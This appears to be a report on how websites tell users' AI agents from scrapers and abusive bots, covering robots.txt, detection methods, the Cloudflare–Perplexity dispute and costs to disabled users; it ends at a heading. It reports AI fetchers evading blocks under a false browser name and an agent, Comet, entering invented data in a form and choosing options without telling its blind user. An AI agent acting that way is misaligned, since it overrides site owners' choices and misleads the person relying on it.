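# Telling users' AI agents apart from unwanted bots in web access rules

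## Users' agents, crawlers, scrapers and abusive bots

Site owners have long used rules and technical defences to keep unwanted software off their websites. Few of them had in mind the delegated agent, which is AI software that acts on websites on a particular user's instructions and within limits that user set. For example, a blind shopper might ask an assistant in the browser to buy the week's groceries. The assistant searches the shop's site, compares products, fills the basket and waits for the shopper's approval before paying. For this shopper it works as assistive technology, meaning software or equipment that a disabled person uses to do what a site's ordinary interface makes difficult. At the same time, a rival supermarket might use a scraper to copy every price in the shop. A scraper is a program that extracts content or data from websites in bulk, often for reuse elsewhere. The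 shop wants to serve the assistant and block the scraper, but both are automated and look up some of the same prices, and the shop has to tell them apart by what reaches its server.

### What a site receives

A website receives little information when a visit begins, and none of it shows whether a person pressed a key. The visit starts with a request, which is a few lines of text. The example in *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for these exchanges, has four lines, which give the file wanted, the name and version of the program making the request, the name of the site, and the languages the sender prefers. A real browser adds more lines, along with any cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in a browser to recognise a returning customer. The request also comes from an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the network.

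The line with the program's name is the user-agent string. The sender writes it, so the sender can write anything. OpenAI publishes the strings of its own bots, and the example for its search crawler opens just as a Chrome browser on a Mac would, with the crawler's name, OAI-SearchBot, tacked on at the end. Cut off the ending and the site sees Chrome. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large part of the web, has accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding crawlers behind a browser's name in this way. False names are common enough to spoil a site's statistics, according to Elbeyoglu (2026), in *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, who advises site owners to check a claimed name against the addresses that the operator has published. (The operator is the company or person that runs the software or its servers.)

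A site's owner can use robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address, to ask crawlers not to visit certain pages. A crawler is a program that visits many pages on its operator's own schedule, for example to build a search index. Martijn Koster devised the file in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made it a formal standard, RFC 9309. The file consists of groups, each with the names of one or more crawlers and a list of paths they may or may not open. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does. If two rules match the same page, the longer one applies, and if no rule matches, the page is open. The grocery shop could write `User-agent: *` and under it `Disallow: /prices/` to ask every crawler it had not named elsewhere to keep away from the price pages.

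A robots.txt file lists what crawlers should do, but it can't enforce those rules. The Robots Exclusion Protocol says the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and recommends real access controls, such as a login, for anything that needs protection. It also warns that listing a path in the file makes the path's existence public.

It is unclear whether robots.txt rules cover a shopper's AI assistant. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, applies to "automatic clients known as crawlers" and aims to prevent the inconvenience of crawlers visiting an entire site. Its sentence "Crawlers are automated clients" could be read to include an assistant buying groceries, but its example, a search engine's program that follows links from page to page, could not. Operators disagree about whether the rules apply. OpenAI writes that they "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the bot that opens a page when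 someone asks ChatGPT a question, because a user initiated the visit. TollBit (2026), a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, quotes Google's documentation to the same effect for Google-Agent and explains the reasoning that browsers don't check robots.txt, so software directed by a person needn't either. Anthropic, however, says that all three of its bots obey the file, including the one that fetches pages for users, as the marketing news site PPC Land reports. A shop that uses robots.txt to block each company's user fetcher will therefore keep out Anthropic's but may still get visits from OpenAI's.

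The comparison with browsers works well for an agent that opens the pages one shopper wants, but it weakens as the number of pages per instruction grows. An agent that opens four thousand pages to answer one question is doing what the standard was written to restrain, regardless of who asked.

### Three ways to build a delegated agent

How much the site can tell depends largely on where the agent's browser runs.

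The blind shopper's assistant steers the browser on the shopper's own device. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to arrange this. The agent can take control of a browser in which the user has already logged in, work through a browser plug-in, or receive the user's login cookies. The shop then sees a home internet connection, an ordinary browser name and a returning customer's account, just as it would if the shopper were clicking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes agents that often act indistinguishably from users. It counts this as a gap in accountability, since nobody can show afterwards whether the user or the agent placed an order. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report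 from Cloudflare's traffic that a session often passes from person to agent and back, as when someone browses a shop and leaves the checkout to an assistant.

An operator can instead run the browser on its own servers and let the user direct it remotely. ChatGPT agent works like this, and companies such as Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out remote browsers for others to build on. The shop sees a complete browser that loads pictures, runs scripts and clicks buttons, but the connection comes from a data centre, and the browser holds no cookies from earlier visits unless the user logs in there. A hundred shoppers who use the same service can look like one very busy visitor. But the operator controls every request its servers send and can sign it. *The age of agents* (Lee) lists ChatGPT agent, Browserbase and Anchor Browser among the first that Cloudflare recognised by signature, using Web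 Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signing bot requests cryptographically. The signature identifies the operator but not the shopper.

The on-demand fetcher is the simplest of the designs. It retrieves a page when a user has just asked a question that needs it. ChatGPT-User, for example, sends its own name from IP addresses that OpenAI publishes, and it doesn't move a cursor. It can look up the price of oat milk for the shopper but can't add a carton to the basket.

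The agent that can do the most for a disabled user is therefore the hardest for a site to recognise, while the one that identifies itself does the least. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a scraping bot. This is close to right for an agent in the user's own browser, but too sweeping for fetchers that give their names and for signed cloud browsers.

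### Four questions to ask of a visitor

Who runs it? Whom does it serve? What does it do? How much load does it create? A site that wants to treat its visitors sensibly needs some answer to each. For the grocery shop the answers might look like this:

| Visitor | Who runs it | Whom it serves | What it does | Load on the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind shopper's assistant | An AI company, on the shopper's device | The shopper | Searches, fills a basket, pays | About one customer's worth |
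| Price scraper | A rival, or a firm it hires | The rival | Copies every price | The whole catalogue, over and over |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | OpenAI | Collects text for training models | Many pages, on OpenAI's schedule |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Someone who asked a question | Reads a page | One or a few pages per question |
| Card-testing bot | A fraudster | The fraudster | Tries stolen card numbers at the checkout | Sometimes very little |

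Every row in the table describes automated traffic, so knowing that a visitor is automated doesn't help fill in the cells. Knowing what belongs in one cell doesn't settle the others either. OpenAI runs both GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, so a shop that knows only the operator can't tell whether a customer is waiting for the response. The card tester may send fewer requests than a well-behaved search crawler and still do far more damage. The scraper and the assistant do the same thing on the oat milk page and differ only in who benefits and how many requests they send.

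Many sites use blanket blocking, which refuses all automated visitors regardless of whom they serve or what they do. Pattison and colleagues find that present practice draws few distinctions between malicious bots and agents with a user's express authority. Even companies that sell finer controls use the terms loosely. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write for Cloudflare that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold in 2026, citing as evidence that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that figure includes search crawlers, scrapers and fraud tools. Cloudflare's newer controls do separate search, training and agent bots, but the agent category covers both fetching data and making purchases, as *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains, and a shop's owner may well want to treat the two differently.

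Pattison and colleagues defend a principled distinction between earlier bots and the new AI agents. Earlier bots mostly did things no human user could do alone, such as copying a catalogue overnight, whereas a user can confine an agent to what the user could do and is entitled to do. They concede that agents can also work on a superhuman scale. An agent asked to pick a restaurant, for example, may scrape reviews from many pages or give the scraping to a sub-agent. The distinction therefore depends on what the agent does, and a site can't apply it if it knows only that a visitor is an AI agent.

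A visitor can also serve both a user and its operator at once. If a shopping assistant that reads prices for a million customers runs on its operator's servers, the operator could keep those prices to build a price database or train a model. The shop would see the same requests either way. OpenAI states in its list of bots that it does not train its generative models on what its advertisement checker collects, but the entry for ChatGPT-User has no such statement. Mixed purposes are already routine among crawlers. Weiss and colleagues count over 36% of crawler activity as mixed-use, from bots that combine search, agent use and training. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it would list such a bot under all of its purposes, where it had previously picked one.

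### How much AI traffic serves users

Cloudflare reported in its review of 2025 traffic that crawling to train AI models, at its peak, ran at 32 times the volume of crawling in response to users' questions and seven to eight times the volume of crawling for AI search. The 32-fold figure is not an average for the year, and user-directed requests grew at least fifteenfold between January and early December.

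Cloudflare can't see how a page is used after a bot fetches it, so it infers the bot's purpose from its name. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) describes how each bot gets a purpose label, with "undeclared" used for bots about which neither the operator nor other industry sources give any information. Cloudflare therefore counts every GPTBot request as training, even though OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both training and search if a site allows both of OpenAI's crawlers. Traffic patterns provide some independent support for the label on user-directed bots. Requests from ChatGPT-User follow a daily and weekly cycle and dipped between June and August, when students and office workers were away, while training crawlers show no such cycle.

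The newest figures are for November 2026. Elbeyoglu took them from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics service, as shares of all requests from AI bots:

| Purpose | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.9% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Mixed | 50.8% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Search | 2.6% | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| User action | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

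Training crawlers now make between 11 and 12 times as many requests as user-directed bots, down from 32 times, but part of the drop comes from changes in how Cloudflare classifies bots. The 2025 scheme had no mixed category, and if every mixed request counted as training, the November ratio would be about 23. Cloudflare also revised its labels during 2026, which raised July's training share from 44.7% to 50.6% and cut the search share from 11.6% to 5.6%, although no bot's behavior had changed. The company's own figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile. Weiss and colleagues attribute 22% of crawler requests that spring to training, while Cloudflare put training at nearly 80% of AI crawling in July, presumably because the two count different sets of bots. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) groups the Radar data by type of bot, counting only bots whose identity Cloudflare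 has verified, and finds that AI crawlers outnumber AI assistants by less than seven to one. Together, these data support only the modest conclusion that visits on users' behalf are a small but growing part of the AI traffic that Cloudflare can label.

The user-action row also seems to leave out most of the agents that do more than read. Four on-demand fetchers, ChatGPT-User, DuckAssistBot, Perplexity-User and Meta-ExternalFetcher, account for 3.5 of its 3.6 percentage points. ChatGPT agent, the cloud browser, has no user-agent string in Radar and appears only in a separate count of traffic by operator. In that count, it made 57.5% of OpenAI's bot requests in November, compared with GPTBot's 24.5%. Its requests were roughly 6.9% of all bot traffic on Cloudflare's network. That share may be inflated because a full browser sends a separate request for each picture and script on a page. Radar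 also listed hardly any ChatGPT agent traffic before October, so part of the increase may come from a change in how the traffic was counted. Still, the figures suggest that cloud agents already send far more requests than the 3.6% implies. The blind shopper's assistant probably appears in none of these figures, because it reaches the shop as an ordinary browser on a home connection. Cloudflare will count it as a person unless its behaviour shows that it is automated.

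## How sites detect and block automation

Websites, or companies such as Cloudflare working for them, check visitors repeatedly, starting with the first request and sometimes continuing until payment. In each check, they measure something simple, such as an IP address or the path of a mouse, and infer from it whether a person is there.

### Checks on the first requests

In the simplest check, a site compares a visitor's user-agent string with a list of bots it admits or refuses, and infers the visitor's operator and purpose from the match. Cloudflare gave every customer separate settings for search, training and agent bots (*New options to manage AI traffic*, 2026). Domains that joined from 15 September 2026 have a stricter default, which blocks training and agent bots on pages with ads unless the owner opts out (Cloudflare, *Changelog*). The agent category includes bots that fetch a page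 when a user asks, so the default can block an agent fetching a recipe for a blind cook.

Blocking automated visitors by name mostly affects those that identify themselves. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website, turned on both AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan and had seven AI browsing agents try to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Six completed the tasks. The seventh, Meta's Manus, is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and the researchers think it was blocked because it identified itself.

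A site can also check which network a visitor's IP address belongs to and whether abuse has come from that address before. A data centre suggests a program and a home connection suggests a person, so the check counts against agents in cloud browsers, while the blind shopper's assistant passes. The check also assumes that an address stands for one household or firm, but Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet providers and VPNs can put hundreds or even thousands of people behind a single address. If a site blocks that address because one person runs a scraper, it shuts out everyone else who shares it. According to Slashdot's *ISPs More Likely To Throttle Netizens Who Connect Through Carrier-Grade NAT*, the research suggests that carriers in Africa and Asia share addresses more than carriers elsewhere.

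A browser fingerprint is the combination of technical details that a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines* describes an invisible script that looks for fingerprints typical of automated browsers, including those that run without a visible window. ChatGPT agent stood out on Wang and colleagues' test site because it reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, whether it identified its system as Linux or Mac. But OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use all had the same fingerprint on a Mac, because it mostly reflected the laptop they ran on. A person with that model of laptop could plausibly have the same fingerprint, so blocking it could block the person too.

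Rate limits count the requests from an address, cookie or account over a set period and treat anything faster than a person could click as a machine. In Cloudflare's example, neighbours who share an address in an apartment building can look like a bot when they open the same site at once, and so can shoppers who share a cloud agent service. Scrapers can get around the limits by spreading their requests over many addresses. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, described bots that left hundreds of junk baskets on a small shop's site and came from too many address ranges for rate limits to work. Requiring a login to fill a basket would have helped, but shop owners objected because they wanted to keep guest checkout.

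### Checks on the page and at login

Once the page has loaded, a script can track how the visitor uses it. *Introducing Precursor* (Elmore and Wolters) describes a Cloudflare system, launched in July 2026, that records pointer movement, typing rhythm, changes of focus between parts of the page, and whether the page is visible. The server looks for combinations that make no sense, such as typing when no text field is active. It also checks whether the pointer moves as it would if a person were controlling it. People move a mouse in arcs, overshoot and tremble slightly, while simple automation moves it in straight lines at a steady speed.

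The seven agents in Wang and colleagues' test were easy to spot this way. Their pointers jumped to each target with no movement in between, and three of the agents pasted text instead of typing it. But someone who works by keyboard, screen reader or dictation may also click without moving a mouse, or enter a whole sentence at once. The human sessions in the study came from 56 undergraduates, which the researchers acknowledge is a narrow sample, so the results can't show how often a detector would mistake people who work in these ways for agents.

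A CAPTCHA sets a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photos with traffic lights. If the answer is right, the server gives the browser a token that works like a temporary pass. An invisible challenge has the browser run scripts instead, and shows a visible task only if the results are inconclusive. Cloudflare's version, Turnstile, runs nearly 3 billion times a day on sensitive pages such as login, sign-up and checkout. Cloudflare put the total for all its security challenges at 5.35 billion a day in 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2023.

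Sites treat passing a CAPTCHA as evidence of a person and failing one as evidence of a bot. Both inferences are now weak, since bots can pass individual CAPTCHAs, as Elmore and Wolters acknowledge, and many disabled people fail them. If an AI assistant hands a picture puzzle back to a blind shopper, the shopper is left with a test that requires sight.

Account checks compare a login with the account's history. If a customer logs in from Leeds and again from Virginia ten minutes later, a rule known as "impossible travel" flags the password as stolen. *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents*, published by Gradient, an investor in companies that build such agents, points out that cloud agents can trigger the rule in normal use because their data centre may be an ocean away from the user. A customer who switches on a VPN can trigger it too.

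A site can also use accounts to identify whom an agent serves, which the earlier checks can't do. Cloudflare's account-protection service now shows when an AI assistant it recognises logs in or signs up, and for which account. A shop can then act against one abusive customer without blocking the assistant for everyone else. The feature covers only logins and sign-ups, and assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise still look like ordinary traffic.

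### How well detectors separate agents from people

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,000 sessions from each agent and 546 from the students. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The classifier scored about 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone. Using behaviour alone, it scored 0.9994 on the kinds of task it had trained on, but only 0.63 to 0.80 when the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. Adding fingerprints raised the score on the third task above 0.93, though this may overstate how well the method works, since each agent ran on the same few machines in training and in testing.

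Most commercial detectors classify each visitor as a human or a bot, but an agent in a real browser fits neither category well. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to make this distinction and tested them on sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth detected every agent session, but it relied on side effects such as missing scroll events, which the researchers consider brittle. The models they retrained with "agent" as a third category identified every agent session.

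That result is less useful to a shop than it sounds, because the bot sessions were synthetic and the agent sessions came from one model using one browser-control tool, Playwright. The detectors recognised the tool, which doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. A scraper built on Playwright might therefore also get the "agent" label, and the label doesn't show whether a user is waiting. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) found that Wang and colleagues' classifier still flags agents that make no effort to hide but can mistake disguised ones for people.

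### Why a better filter can exclude more users' agents

Cloudflare gives each request a score from 1 to 99 (*Bot scores*). A score of 1 means the request is almost certainly automated, 2 to 29 means it is probably automated, and 30 or more means it probably came from a person. Verified bots form a separate group. Site owners can block or challenge every request below a score they choose. The score measures only how automated a visitor seems, so an agent acting faithfully for its user can be blocked along with unwanted bots.

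Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 sessions, of which 780,000 come from people, 200,000 from scrapers and 20,000 from delegated agents. Its filter wrongly flags 1% of human sessions and catches either 95% or 99% of automated ones.

| Visitor | Sessions | Blocked at 95% detection | Blocked at 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 780,000 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Scrapers | 200,000 | 190,000 | 198,000 |
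| Delegated agents | 20,000 | 19,000 | 19,800 |

At 95%, the filter blocks 216,800 sessions, and about 12% of those are people or agents working for them. Upgrading to 99% stops another 8,000 scrapers and 800 delegated agents, reducing the number of agents that get through from 1,000 to 200. Better detection of automation blocks more of users' agents because the filter correctly classifies them as automated.

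The example assumes that the filter catches agents as often as it catches scrapers. A detector that passed 39.1% of agents as human, like the weakest one in Choudhary and colleagues' study, would block 12,180 of the 20,000. The other 7,820 would get in only because the detector misclassified them, and would lose access once the vendor fixed it. Real sites may also see a different mix of visitors. Search Engine Journal cites Cloudflare data in which bots made 60.6% of requests for web pages in the week to 10 August 2026, though that figure counts requests, not sessions, and includes search crawlers.

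### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding its crawlers. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they blocked both of its declared bots, the crawler PerplexityBot and the on-demand fetcher Perplexity-User. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought new domains that were not publicly listed or indexed by any search engine. It barred all bots in robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's two bots. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

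Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests followed that were labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated that its network received 20 to 25 million requests a day under the declared name and 3 to 6 million under the false one. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. It also stopped when robots.txt allowed it but the site returned a block page.

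Perplexity argued in its reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. It said its assistant opens a page because a person has asked a question, uses the content at once, and neither stores it nor trains on it. Perplexity also disputed Cloudflare's numbers, saying Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser service whose 3 to 6 million daily requests were mostly unrelated to Perplexity. It said its own use of BrowserBase was fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

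Perplexity has the better argument about what "crawling" means. Every answer in Cloudflare's test followed a question that someone had typed, and RFC 9309 was written for crawlers. Corral and colleagues apply the standard to user-requested fetches without explaining why it should cover them. Perplexity also compared itself to Google, whose user-triggered fetchers bypass robots.txt too. That comparison was weaker in 2025. Montti noted in *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants* that Google's fetchers did things like reading text aloud or verifying sites. The comparison is closer now that Google takes the same position for Google-Agent.

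The distinction between fetching and crawling doesn't excuse evading the firewall, though, because the test sites had blocked Perplexity-User, the on-demand fetcher, by name. Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog, pointed out that Perplexity's reply didn't explain the false browser name. The BrowserBase explanation, if true, would account for most of the traffic but not for the answers about the unlisted sites. Perplexity must have got that content somehow, and even its admitted use of BrowserBase would have been enough to fetch it. The 3 to 6 million figure is harder to judge. Cloudflare said only that it had identified the traffic by machine learning and network signals, and Perplexity complained that Cloudflare wouldn't explain its method. Cloudflare also sells the blocking tools that its post recommends.

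### Should robots.txt bind on-demand fetchers?

Fetchers have been inconsistent about robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) scored bots' compliance from 0 to 1. When the file barred bots from the whole site, ChatGPT-User scored 1.000 and PerplexityBot 0.202, but ChatGPT-User scored only 0.131 on a rule about particular endpoints. The study also recorded OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT-User would respect the file. OpenAI no longer makes that promise, although Cloudflare had cited the company as a good example for keeping it.

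Publishers have a fair case for requiring fetchers to obey robots.txt. A fetcher can deliver an article to a reader who never sees the ads that paid for it. Cloudflare lists this cost, among others, in a November 2026 paper that Rijo (2026) describes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Robots.txt is also free and takes a minute to edit, which matters to a small site that can't afford a bot-management contract. The opposing argument compares fetchers to browsers, and the comparison holds up well when a fetcher opens one page for one waiting reader. Many `User-agent: *` rules also predate AI fetchers, so they are weak evidence of what the owner wants from one.

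It seems reasonable for an operator to decide whether to follow robots.txt based on what the site owner wrote. If the file names ChatGPT-User or Perplexity-User, the owner has made a decision about fetchers, and the operator should respect it. A general rule against all crawlers is much weaker evidence of that decision, and an operator can defend fetching a single page despite it, though not thousands. In either case, a fetcher should not return under a false name after a refusal, because that takes the choice away from the owner and gives sites a reason to distrust honest fetchers. Respecting named refusals will also shut out some disabled people who rely on the refused fetcher.

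### From single checks to trust ratings

During 2026 Cloudflare started to rate visitors continuously. With Precursor, a visitor who has passed a challenge can lose that clearance if its behaviour later changes. Lee and Elmore, explaining the approach in August 2026, say that suspicious behaviour often starts partway through a visit, where a single check would miss it. They define risk as the chance that a particular action is harmful, which can change from moment to moment, and trust as something that builds up over time from reputation. A bot earns verified status by declaring itself honestly and keeps it by not abusing that trust. In one 24-hour period, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, which are roughly websites. Lee and Elmore give no error rate, so these figures don't show how accurate the system is.

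Some of this should help delegated agents. Lee and Elmore propose queues that slow legitimate automated visitors, such as shopping agents, without refusing them. By November, Cloudflare was arguing in the paper Rijo describes that blocking intermediaries outright "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". It had also begun to let sites set separate rules for each of the leading personal agents.

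The August plans also include a defence that feeds unwanted bots fake content, such as false prices or stock levels. A blocked assistant can tell the shopper that the site refused it. But if the system misclassifies the assistant as an unwanted bot and shows it a false price, the assistant will pass the price on, and a blind shopper may have no easy way to check it.

An agent also has to be identifiable to earn a reputation. The operator of a cloud agent can build up a record, but the assistant in the blind shopper's browser looks like an ordinary copy of Chrome. Its rating will probably depend on how human the session looks, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' study did badly on that. Perplexity warned in 2025 of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a person's tools. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry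 is reasonable when one firm rates visitors across what it says is more than 20% of the web.

Rating visitors continuously also means monitoring all of them. CyberInsider called Precursor a significant expansion of monitoring because it adds a script to every page of a participating site. Cloudflare says the script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys are pressed, and doesn't tie the data to accounts or lasting profiles. Site owners can run Precursor in a monitor mode that leaves bot scores unchanged. A shop could use this mode to test the system with people who navigate by screen reader or keyboard before letting it block anyone.

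## Who bears the costs of blocking and of access

When a site blocks a delegated agent, the user loses whatever the agent was about to do for them. If the site admits the agent, it pays to serve the visit and may earn nothing from it. Researchers have measured neither harm well, and the best figures are only indirect evidence about delegated agents. Those on harm to disabled people come from CAPTCHAs that people tried to solve themselves, and those on harm to sites come from crawlers that collect training data.

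Plenty of evidence shows that sites block agents. In October 2026 The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's assistant Muse and that Delta Air Lines was stopping agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab kept agents out of customers' accounts, citing security, and Yelp admitted agents only if it was paid for its data. Other blocks seem accidental. Human-verification prompts stopped agents even at Walmart, which had agreed to let Muse shop there, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. These reports come from companies and annoyed users, so they can't show how often agents fail or how many of the people affected are disabled.

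### Blind and low-vision people

For visitors who can't see a picture CAPTCHA, many sites offer a recording of a voice reading digits or words over noise. The test is hard for anyone, and harder with a screen reader, because its speech plays over the recording while the visitor moves from the play button to the answer box.

*Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use* (Bigham and Cavender, 2009) tested audio CAPTCHAs with more than 150 blind and sighted people. Blind participants solved 43% on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, about 32% of blind visitors would still be locked out after two tries and 19% after three. *Towards a Universally Usable CAPTCHA* (Sauer, Hochheiser and colleagues, 2008), a smaller study with blind users, found a success rate of 46% and an average time of about 65 seconds. Both studies are old, and invisible checks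 now let many visitors skip the puzzle. But part of the difficulty came from the playback controls, which sites could have fixed. When Bigham and Cavender put the controls inside the answer box, blind participants' success rate rose by 59%.

A delegated agent could spare a blind user not only CAPTCHAs but also many other obstacles, such as unlabelled buttons and date pickers that only work with a mouse. It is harder to establish how many disabled people want this. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the American Foundation for the Blind ran between July and October 2025 among 1,070 American AI users with disabilities and 665 without. Of the disabled participants, 44% used AI to describe images, compared with 26% of the others. Among people who used voice assistants such as Siri, 87% of blind and low-vision users searched the web by voice and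 82% dictated messages, compared with 74% and 54% of sighted users.

Blind people who use AI already rely on it for ordinary tasks, often more than sighted people do. The figures don't measure demand for browsing agents, because the survey counted Siri and automatic captions as AI. The sample also included only people who already used AI, and 72% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants had reservations about handing things over to AI. For a technical support call that required an account number, 73% preferred a human to a chatbot. Among disabled participants, 36% put privacy ahead of the benefits of AI.

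In a small study from the Politecnico di Milano, *“Zooming In” on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) watched one disabled man use Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, by voice in May 2026. He is a 31-year-old computer engineer who is blind in one eye and has less than a twentieth of normal vision in the other. He had to find and configure a product on a commercial site, then fill in a form on a government portal. He liked how fluid the conversation was and how readily Comet gave more or less detail when he asked.

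The agent also made two serious mistakes. It filled in the government form with invented data without asking him to confirm it, and on the shopping task it chose a product option for him without telling him there was a choice. During a long pause, Comet made no sound to show that it was still working. The participant could tell only because he knew that such systems can be slow and could make out a coloured animation at the edge of the screen, which a blind user could not have seen.

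A study of one participant can show that these failures happen and that one expert still found the approach promising. It can't show how often they happen, whether an agent works better than a screen reader, or what someone without his training would think of it. The participant doesn't use speech output in daily life, so he can't represent screen reader users either. Colazzo and Anzillotti say that their findings don't generalise, and they point to larger work from 2026. Shin and colleagues studied visually impaired people shopping through a voice-driven agent. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues documented how hard it still is for blind and low-vision people to oversee agents designed for sighted users.

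This research supports the claim that an agent can do useful work for a visually impaired person, but none of it measured blocking, so the harm of blocking is inferred. Users may also be penalized personally. Pattison and colleagues note that the head of product at X threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access of the kind that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, provides. A blind user who lost an account that way would lose access through a screen reader as well as through the agent.

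### People with motor or cognitive disabilities

Behavioural checks can mistake dictation or keyboard use for automation, and may also flag people who use a switch device or whose hands shake. Picture puzzles require many accurate clicks, sometimes within a time limit. People with cognitive disabilities may struggle to understand the instructions or remember several steps. An agent could replace fifty clicks with one spoken request, but if a site blocks the agent, the user has to make those clicks.

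This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey included 159 people with physical disabilities, 58 with learning disabilities and 9 with intellectual disabilities, and the last two groups are too small to support any rate. The survey's closest evidence is about hiring. Of the job seekers, 42% had to take an automated test or interview, and more disabled people than nondisabled people reported difficulties with it. Some had to turn off their assistive technology, and others felt they were judged against neurotypical standards. Bot checks differ from job tests, but both are built on the assumption that there is a normal way to use a computer. Vendors such as Cloudflare could settle the question by publishing how often their checks wrongly stop people who use switches, dictation or keyboards.

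### People behind shared addresses and privacy tools

The harm to people who share an internet address is better measured. Giotsas and Fayed found that sites on Cloudflare's network rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as other addresses, even though traffic from shared addresses was less likely to come from bots.

Users of Tor have a similar problem. Tor hides a person's location by passing traffic through a series of volunteers' computers, and one abusive user can get the last computer in the series blocked for everyone who uses it. Khattak, Fifield and colleagues (2016) found in *Do You See What I See?* that 3.67% of the thousand most popular sites blocked Tor users or gave them a worse service. That count is ten years old, and tools for filtering visitors have since become cheaper and more common.

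### Small developers, archivists and researchers

A large company can negotiate when a site blocks its agent. After Amazon blocked Muse, Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. A two-person firm that builds an agent for people with tremors cannot do this, and has to earn recognition from the companies that filter traffic. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Cloudflare's programme for recognised bots requires an application, compliance with its policies and a minimum volume of traffic, and it delists agents that become inactive. A specialised agent with few users may never reach that volume, and will struggle to grow if sites block it. The cloud browser service Browserbase complains that defences built to stop abuse limit agents doing meaningful work. Browserbase sells a way around the problem, so its complaint is weak evidence, but a presentation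 to an IETF working group on reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, made a similar point. Its slides describe agents as "guilty by association" and concede that anti-abuse operators "are in the way right now". It is unknown how many small agents have failed for this reason.

Archives have to copy pages in bulk, so they can't defend their access by comparing themselves to a human visitor. They can also lose access because of what others do with their copies. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, to Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. This harms future readers, who can't recover a page that nobody saved.

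Academic researchers lose data in the same way. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text, and found that within about a year new robots.txt restrictions covered roughly 5% of it, and 28% of its most important and best-maintained sources. Site owners wrote most of these rules with AI companies in mind, but a university that respects robots.txt also follows them. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, argue that the public loses as well, because reliable information becomes harder to find. That seems right for people who get their answers from an assistant, which can only draw on sites that still admit it, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

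### What a visit costs the site

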